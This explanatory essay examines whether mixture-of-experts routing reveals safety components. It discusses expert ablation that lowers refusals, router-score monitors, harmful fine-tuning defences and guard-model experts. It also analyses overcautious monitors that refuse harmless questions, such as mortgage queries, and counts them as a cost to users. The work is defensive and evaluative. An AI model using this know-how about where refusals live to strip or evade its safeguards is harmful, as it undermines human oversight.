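C came last in the ranking, so researchers who switched off only the top-ranked experts would have missed it. Suppose that without C, refusals fall from 45 to 33 out of 50 on financial requests, and from 45 to 32 out of 50 on requests about other subjects. Each fall is about three standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison. Suppose also that accuracy doesn't change on finance questions or on 500 questions about other subjects, and that the replies aren't garbled.

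The other 511 experts serve as controls, and many of them get about as much traffic as C. Suppose none of them lowers refusals by more than 9. Picking the largest of 512 effects favours lucky results, but we'd expect only about 0.002 experts to show a split as uneven as C's by chance. The test may still overestimate the fall in refusals, so the researchers repeat it on another 100 prompts, where refusals drop from 91 to 69.

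C can affect refusals without a large harm effect because its output may differ between harmful and harmless requests even though its routing share barely does. Something similar may happen in real models. Marbut and colleagues took the difference between each expert's average output on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and measured how much subtracting this difference from the layer's output reduced refusals. They compared experts with large routing differences to randomly chosen experts without them. In gpt-oss-20b, the experts with large routing differences had more effect. In Mixtral and OLMoE they had no more effect than the random experts, and when Mixtral had standing safety instructions, the random experts had more effect on average. Marbut and colleagues suggest that routing differences may pick out experts that detect harm, while other experts control the response. Experts B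 and C differ in this way. However, the experiment changed the layer's output instead of switching an expert off, so it doesn't show how much each expert contributes to refusals in normal use.

Expert A also has a real counterpart, though an engineered one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can then remove. In a Qwen3.5 model, the score on hazardous biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, while the score on MMLU's general questions fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. The loss is concentrated in one subject but not confined to it, so a researcher who required no change elsewhere before calling something a topic detector might never find one.

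### One change that would give A two roles

Suppose A's share on harmful financial prompts were 30% instead of 18%, with every other number the same. A would still be a finance expert, with a share of 16% on ordinary financial text and 3% on other ordinary text. But within finance, its share would be 14 points higher on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, compared with only 1 point higher outside finance. Its subject effect would be 19.5, its harm effect 7.5 and its interaction 13.

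A's harm effect would now be larger than B's, so ranking experts by that number alone would wrongly make A the better harm detector. The interaction shows that A's harm effect depends on the subject, since its share would still be only 4% on harmful requests about other subjects. A could fairly be called a "safety component for finance", but not a safety component in general.

Changing the refusal counts instead would not have been enough. If switching off A halved the refusals of financial requests, the reason might be that the model no longer understood finance well enough to recognise fraud.

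### From results to labels

The table extends the case to other combinations of results. "Controls" means the comparisons set out in the section on suppression.

| Routing on the four kinds of prompt | Result of suppression | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Large subject effect, small harm effect | Accuracy falls in that subject, and refusals stay within the noise | Topic detector (expert A) |
| Harm effect in every subject, including on harmful requests the model answers | No change beyond the noise | Harm detector, with no role in refusal shown (expert B) |
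| Any | Refusals fall across subjects by more than with controls, and accuracy holds | Refusal component (expert C) |
| Harm effect in one subject only | Any, if accuracy in other subjects holds | Safety component for that subject |
| Large subject effect | Refusals fall across subjects, and accuracy falls in that subject only | Several roles |
| Any | Refusals and accuracy both fall across subjects | Generally important |
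| Effects within the noise, or prompts not matched by subject | Changes within the noise, or controls missing | Undetermined |

Many published results belong in the last row, including Siddiky's for Mixtral, which came without random controls or a test of accuracy.

### What a report should state

A reader can only use the table if the researchers publish enough to place a component in it. They should state:

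- where the harmful and harmless prompts came from, how many there were, and what share of each set was about each subject. In this case, the figures of 60% and 10% would have been enough to cast doubt on A.
- which tokens and layers they counted, and whether they counted selections or added up routing weights.
- how many components they examined, including those they discarded. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), a study of a different behaviour, corrects its McNemar tests jointly for all 408 of its comparisons.
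- which controls they ran, how these matched the candidate in number, traffic and layers, and how much the results differed between two runs of the unmodified model.
- how many replies changed in each direction, for each subject, along with accuracy by subject. If several prompts are versions of one request, they should give the number of separate requests and adjust the standard errors. Miller found that this adjustment tripled the standard error on one reading test.
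- the results on held-out prompts, preferably from another source, and the size of effect that they had decided beforehand to treat as negligible.

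## What the label decides in monitoring, fine-tuning and model design

Developers have started to build on the idea that a model's routing reflects safety. They use router scores to flag dangerous requests, protect a model's routes during fine-tuning, and train experts for particular kinds of harm. If the expert in the fraud example is really a finance expert, each of these uses goes wrong in a different way.

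### Detectors that read the router's scores

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, built a detector of unsafe requests for two MoE models that accept images as well as text, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. They run the model on a request and collect the router's scores for every expert in every layer at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe uses these scores, 6,144 of them in Qwen3-VL, to estimate the probability that the request is unsafe. If the probability reaches 0.4, the system starts the reply with a fixed refusal. The detector adds almost no computation because the model already computes the router scores.

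The training data came from HoliSafe, a benchmark that labels each image, each question and each combination of the two as safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 requests of each of five kinds, plus 200 harmless ones from another dataset. The table shows the percentage of errors on new requests, where an error means refusing a harmless request or answering a request of any of the other four kinds.

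| Kind of request | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL with detector | Kimi-VL | Kimi-VL with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe only in combination | 50.5 | 2.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe text, safe image | 15.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 0.5 |
| Safe text, unsafe image | 84.5 | 14.5 | 93.0 | 13.5 |
| Unsafe text and image | 15.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |

The second row is the most impressive because neither the image nor the text is unsafe by itself, so a detector that responded only to alarming words would fail. But a detector could still succeed by recognising subjects. One of these requests asked for a funny caption for a photograph of a disabled parking space, while the harmless examples include questions about gardens and houses. If pictures related to disability appear mainly in the unsafe requests, recognising them is enough. A fairer test would reuse the same images and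 questions in harmless combinations, by asking what the parking sign means and asking for a funny caption for the garden.

The detector doesn't depend on any particular layer or small group of experts. In Qwen3-VL, versions that used only early, middle or late layers missed about the same number of unsafe requests, though they refused 14.5%, 9.5% and 5.5% of harmless ones, respectively. A version that used only the eight most heavily weighted experts in each layer refused 8.5% of harmless requests, while versions with eight random experts per layer refused 10.7% on average. With 64 experts per layer, the two rates were close (5.5% and 6.2%).

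We should expect this redundancy, because all the scores in a layer come from the same hidden state. If $P_l$ is the router in layer *l*, $h_l$ the hidden state and $w_l$ the detector's weights for that layer, then

$$w_l \cdot (P_l h_l) = (P_l^{\top} w_l) \cdot h_l$$

The left side is what the detector computes from the scores, and the right side is an ordinary linear probe on the hidden state. So the detector's success, like that of *SAFEX*'s probes, doesn't show that any expert specialises in harm. Yang and colleagues also trained a probe directly on the last layer's hidden states, and its average error was 5.3%, compared with 4.4% for the router scores.

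They then ranked the experts by how much higher their scores were on unsafe requests the model refused than on unsafe requests it answered, and compared this ranking with the detector's weights. The correlation was close to zero. Raising the scores of the top-ranked experts also did little, reducing Qwen3-VL's average error from 33.6% to 32.1% at best. A developer can therefore have a useful detector without finding a component that deserves the label "safety expert".

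The detector generalises less well than its low error rates suggest. When the researchers left requests with safe text and an unsafe image out of the training data, Qwen3-VL with the detector answered 83.4% of them, almost as many as without it. Leaving out requests whose text and image are unsafe only in combination raised errors on them from 2% to 32%. Requests with unsafe text remained fairly easy to detect without training examples of that type. The detector seems to combine several signals, some of which work for only one type of request. It might also combine separate signals for different subjects, and leaving one subject at a time out of the training data would show this.

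On two other benchmarks of unsafe requests, the detector blocked every request. Neither benchmark included harmless requests, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have scored just as well. That explanation is unlikely, because adding the detector lowered accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, only from 43.0% to 41.5% in Qwen3-VL and from 43.0% to 37.0% in Kimi-VL. However, if refusals caused the whole drop in Kimi-VL, and were equally likely on questions the model would have got right or wrong, the detector refused about 14% of ordinary exam questions (1 − 37/43). A breakdown by discipline would show whether the refusals were concentrated in subjects such as medicine.

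### What it costs to flag a subject

Suppose an operator mistook expert A from the worked case for a safety expert and flagged every request on which A's routing share exceeded 10%. A's average share was well above 10% on all financial prompts and well below it on the rest. If we ignore variation between prompts, the monitor would therefore flag every financial request and no others. In that example, 60% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones were about finance, so the monitor would look mediocre but useful, catching 60% of the harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

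Suppose that a chatbot receives 10,000 requests in a day, including 10 attempts at fraud, 40 harmful requests about other subjects, and 2,000 ordinary questions about finance. The monitor would flag 2,010 requests, and the 2,000 innocent ones, such as questions about mortgages, would be refused. It would miss 40 of the 50 harmful requests, including those about weapons.

A detector that responds to harm can still wrongly refuse far more questions on one subject than on others. If it refused 5.5% of the 9,950 harmless requests, as Yang and colleagues' detector did on Qwen3-VL, that would be about 547 refusals. These might be tolerable if they were spread evenly across subjects. If they all fell on the 2,000 financial questions, more than a quarter of those questions would go unanswered, and the overall rate would still be 5.5%. Anyone evaluating a detector therefore needs a separate false-alarm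 rate for each subject, measured on harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones.

RouteScan (2026) uses routing to audit models for harmful behaviour. According to PulseAugur's *RouteScan audits MoE LLM safety using non-intrusive routing telemetry*, it analyses low-level records of how a model's experts run on the graphics processors, so auditors don't need access to users' text. PulseAugur reports high accuracy on harmful domains and jailbreaks that were new to the system. This is better evidence than a test on familiar domains, because a detector that had only memorised the subjects of its training prompts should fail on new ones.

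However, PulseAugur mentions no control for subject, such as harmless prompts from the new domains. Without one, a system could pass the test by learning to recognise everyday topics and flagging everything else. This is a particular worry for a system that relies on routing, because there is evidence that routing mostly follows a prompt's topic. Privacy also makes mistakes harder to correct, since an auditor who can't read a flagged request can't see that it was an ordinary question about a bank transfer.

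### Keeping harmful requests on their original routes

When developers let customers fine-tune a model, it may stop refusing harmful requests, even if the customer means no harm. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models this happens because fine-tuning diverts harmful requests from the experts that handle them safely. The paper's defence, SafeMoE, keeps sending those requests to the same experts as before fine-tuning.

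SafeMoE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hu and colleagues applied to a model's outputs, to measure how far a route has drifted. Here it compares the router's probabilities for the experts before and after fine-tuning, at the last token of a harmful instruction. In a layer with two experts, a change from 80% and 20% to 50% and 50% gives a drift of 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. SafeMoE alternates between training on the customer's data and steps that reduce this drift, averaged over all layers and 100 harmful instructions.

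Kim and colleagues tested five large models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples, with and without the defence. The table gives the percentage of their replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe, and their accuracy on 570 exam questions.

| Model | Unsafe: original | Unsafe: fine-tuned | Unsafe: with SafeMoE | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Accuracy: with SafeMoE |
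|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 | 78.9 | 66.5 | 78.4 |

In three smaller models, fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples, SafeMoE reduced the share of unsafe replies from 37–72% to 0–17%. Performance on the ordinary task changed by no more than one percentage point. A rival defence that adds safe examples to the training data left 8–46% of replies unsafe, so SafeMoE appears to do more than reinforce refusals.

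These results are strong evidence that the defence works, but weaker evidence for the explanation behind it. Kim and colleagues rely on *SAFEX* and on Fayyaz and colleagues for the existence of "safety-critical experts", but the experts in *SAFEX* may be important to the model in general rather than to safety in particular. SafeMoE preserves the whole distribution of routing on harmful instructions, whatever the experts involved do, and never identifies a safety expert.

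Keeping the router's scores stable probably preserves more than the routing, because it also keeps the hidden states from changing much in the directions the router uses. Results for Mixtral suggest that this matters for more than safety. Fine-tuning lowered the model's exam accuracy by 12.4 points, and a penalty that applies only to harmful instructions recovered 11.9 of them.

Kim and colleagues also report that drift and unsafe replies rose together during training, with a strong correlation. Two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. The researchers measured drift only on harmful instructions, so it is unclear whether routing on harmless prompts changed just as much. A more direct test would be to take a model fine-tuned without the defence and make it use the original model's routes on harmful requests. If its refusals came back, the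 change in routing would be responsible; otherwise, the damage would lie in what the experts compute or in the hidden states that reach them.

The distinction matters to customers. Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a model on its own documents, and the 100 protected instructions include several about fraud. If the model routes fraud and ordinary finance alike, keeping the fraud requests on their old routes will also limit the changes that the bank is paying for. Kim and colleagues measured how much protection reduces performance on dialogue summaries and database queries, which have little to do with the subjects of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on financial or medical text would be a better test. Protection might also do little against harmful requests on subjects that the 100 instructions don't cover.

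*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, improving safety alignment "via decentralized expertise", according to its full title. Yang and colleagues cite it with research on vulnerabilities that come from small subsets of experts. If a model's refusals depend on a few experts, losing them is dangerous, and spreading their role over many more should make the model more robust. The approach assumes that safety is concentrated to begin with, which may vary between models. Siddiky concluded that safety-relevant routing in Mixtral 8x7B is already distributed rather than dominated by a fixed set of experts.

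Spreading safety also requires knowing which experts to relieve. In the worked case, a developer who mistook A for the safety expert would spread knowledge of finance over more experts and leave refusals as dependent on expert C as before. To check for this, researchers can look at the worst case instead of the average. If *R* is the normal refusal rate and *R*(*T*) the rate with a group of experts *T* switched off, the number to reduce is

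$$\max_{|T| = k} \bigl( R - R(T) \bigr)$$

for groups of some small size *k*. Testing every group is impossible in a large model, so the result will depend on how good the search for damaging groups is.

### Experts that developers trained for a purpose

In ordinary MoE models, researchers have to infer what an expert does. Some newer systems assign experts their roles in advance and combine subject and safety in more than one way.

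Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, built a system also called SafeMoE but unrelated to Kim and colleagues' defence. They added up to 18 small modules (LoRA adapters) to Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model, to serve as experts, and trained each on unsafe answers in a single category of harm, such as cybercrime or animal abuse. They then froze the experts and used 800 safe but informative answers to train a router that combines two experts per token in each layer. The idea is that unsafe answers contain useful knowledge, which the router can use without reproducing the harm.

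Another language model judged 17.4% of Mistral-7B's replies to harmful prompts to be safe, compared with 90.8% of the full system's. Without the router, the individual experts averaged 2.8%. Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the system's safety comes from the router, while the experts supply knowledge.

Their control experiments suggest that the division isn't so clear-cut. They trained the router on the same 800 answers but gave it different experts to choose from. The figures are averages over four categories of harm, and informativeness is scored from 1 to 10.

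| Experts available to the router | Safe replies | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unsafe answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Trained only to refuse | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| Trained on medicine, security, finance and mental health | 15.7% | 2.0 |
| Random, with no training | 80.5% | 1.1 |

If the router supplied safety by itself, the third row should resemble the first. The router seems able to produce safe replies only when its experts give it something suitable to combine. The last row doesn't contradict this, because replies with an informativeness of 1.1 are close to useless, and a useless reply can easily count as safe. The researchers also warn that random adapters aren't neutral. The third row is an imperfect comparison too, since those experts' subjects don't match the categories of harm.

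*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RouteGuard, whose experts do a different job. They are separate guard models that each check conversations for safety violations in one domain: cybersecurity, physical harm, social risks, non-violent misconduct, or the actions of AI agents. Each expert names the violations it finds, or answers "none". A router decides which experts should examine a conversation, and can send it to none of them if it looks harmless.

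The cybersecurity expert is both a topic specialist and a safety component. It should respond to harmful requests about hacking, but not to harmless questions about network security or harmful requests about weapons. In the two-by-two design, this would appear as a large interaction, the pattern labelled "safety component for that subject". Calling the expert a topic detector would be as misleading as calling it a general harm detector.

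Specialising helped in most domains. Mo and colleagues scored the experts from 0 to 100 with a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and compared them with a single guard model of the same size trained on everything. The experts scored 94.4 against the single model's 80.6 on agents' actions and 83.7 against 80.6 on cybersecurity, but slightly lower on non-violent misconduct (81.5 against 82.6). The whole system beat the best single model by less than a point on familiar sources of data and by more on new sources, where it scored 53.0 against 46.4 across all categories of violation pooled together.

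These scores for categories of violation come only from unsafe conversations, so they can't show whether the cybersecurity expert also flags harmless questions about security. The router may hide any such errors by keeping most of those questions from reaching the expert. Running every expert without the router on harmless text from its own domain would show whether it had learned to recognise harm or only its subject.

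### Checking the tests on known cases

The roles of these experts are known because somebody chose them, so researchers could use the experts to check the tests from the earlier sections. They could hide the labels, apply the tests, and see whether the results match what each expert was trained to do.

For an experiment on routing, Mo and colleagues also trained five guard models on all categories of violation, differing only in their random seeds. These generalists are a useful comparison for the five specialists. A sound test should show a strong interaction between subject and harm for the specialists, and little or none for the generalists. If it showed specialisation in both groups, the prompts or the scoring would be at fault.

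Hashemzadeh and colleagues' system is closer to an ordinary MoE model, since its experts sit inside the layers and the router chooses them token by token. It has 18 experts and 18 categories of harm, so a researcher could try to match each expert to its training data from its behaviour alone. Random matching would get one right on average, and five or more right only about 0.4% of the time. Even a modest score would therefore show that an expert's behaviour carries some information about its training data.

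The same system shows how the tests could mislead. Switching off all the added experts turns it back into Mistral-7B, so the share of safe replies would fall from 90.8% to 17.4%. A suppression experiment would therefore show that the experts are essential to safety, which is true of the group combined with its router. But a developer who took out one expert and used it elsewhere as a "safety expert" would get a module that almost always gives unsafe answers. A search confined to the experts would also miss the router, which is the part that learned from safe answers. Counting refusals might miss the effect, because the system is designed to answer harmful requests safely instead of declining them.

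An expert's training data doesn't fully determine how the router uses it. Hashemzadeh and colleagues found that the router chose the experts for national security, sexual content and public disorder across many categories. Each received over 8% of the choices on average, compared with 5.6% under an even split. Classifying the national-security expert as general-purpose would contradict its training label but might describe its role correctly, so researchers should compare a test's result with measurements of the expert in use, as well as with the label.

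Neither system has experts designed to do two unrelated jobs, although experts in ordinary models often seem to do several. Researchers could add some by training, for example, one adapter on both finance and animal abuse and another on both finance and refusals. A test that detected only the finance training in the second adapter could fail in the same way on the expert in the fraud example.
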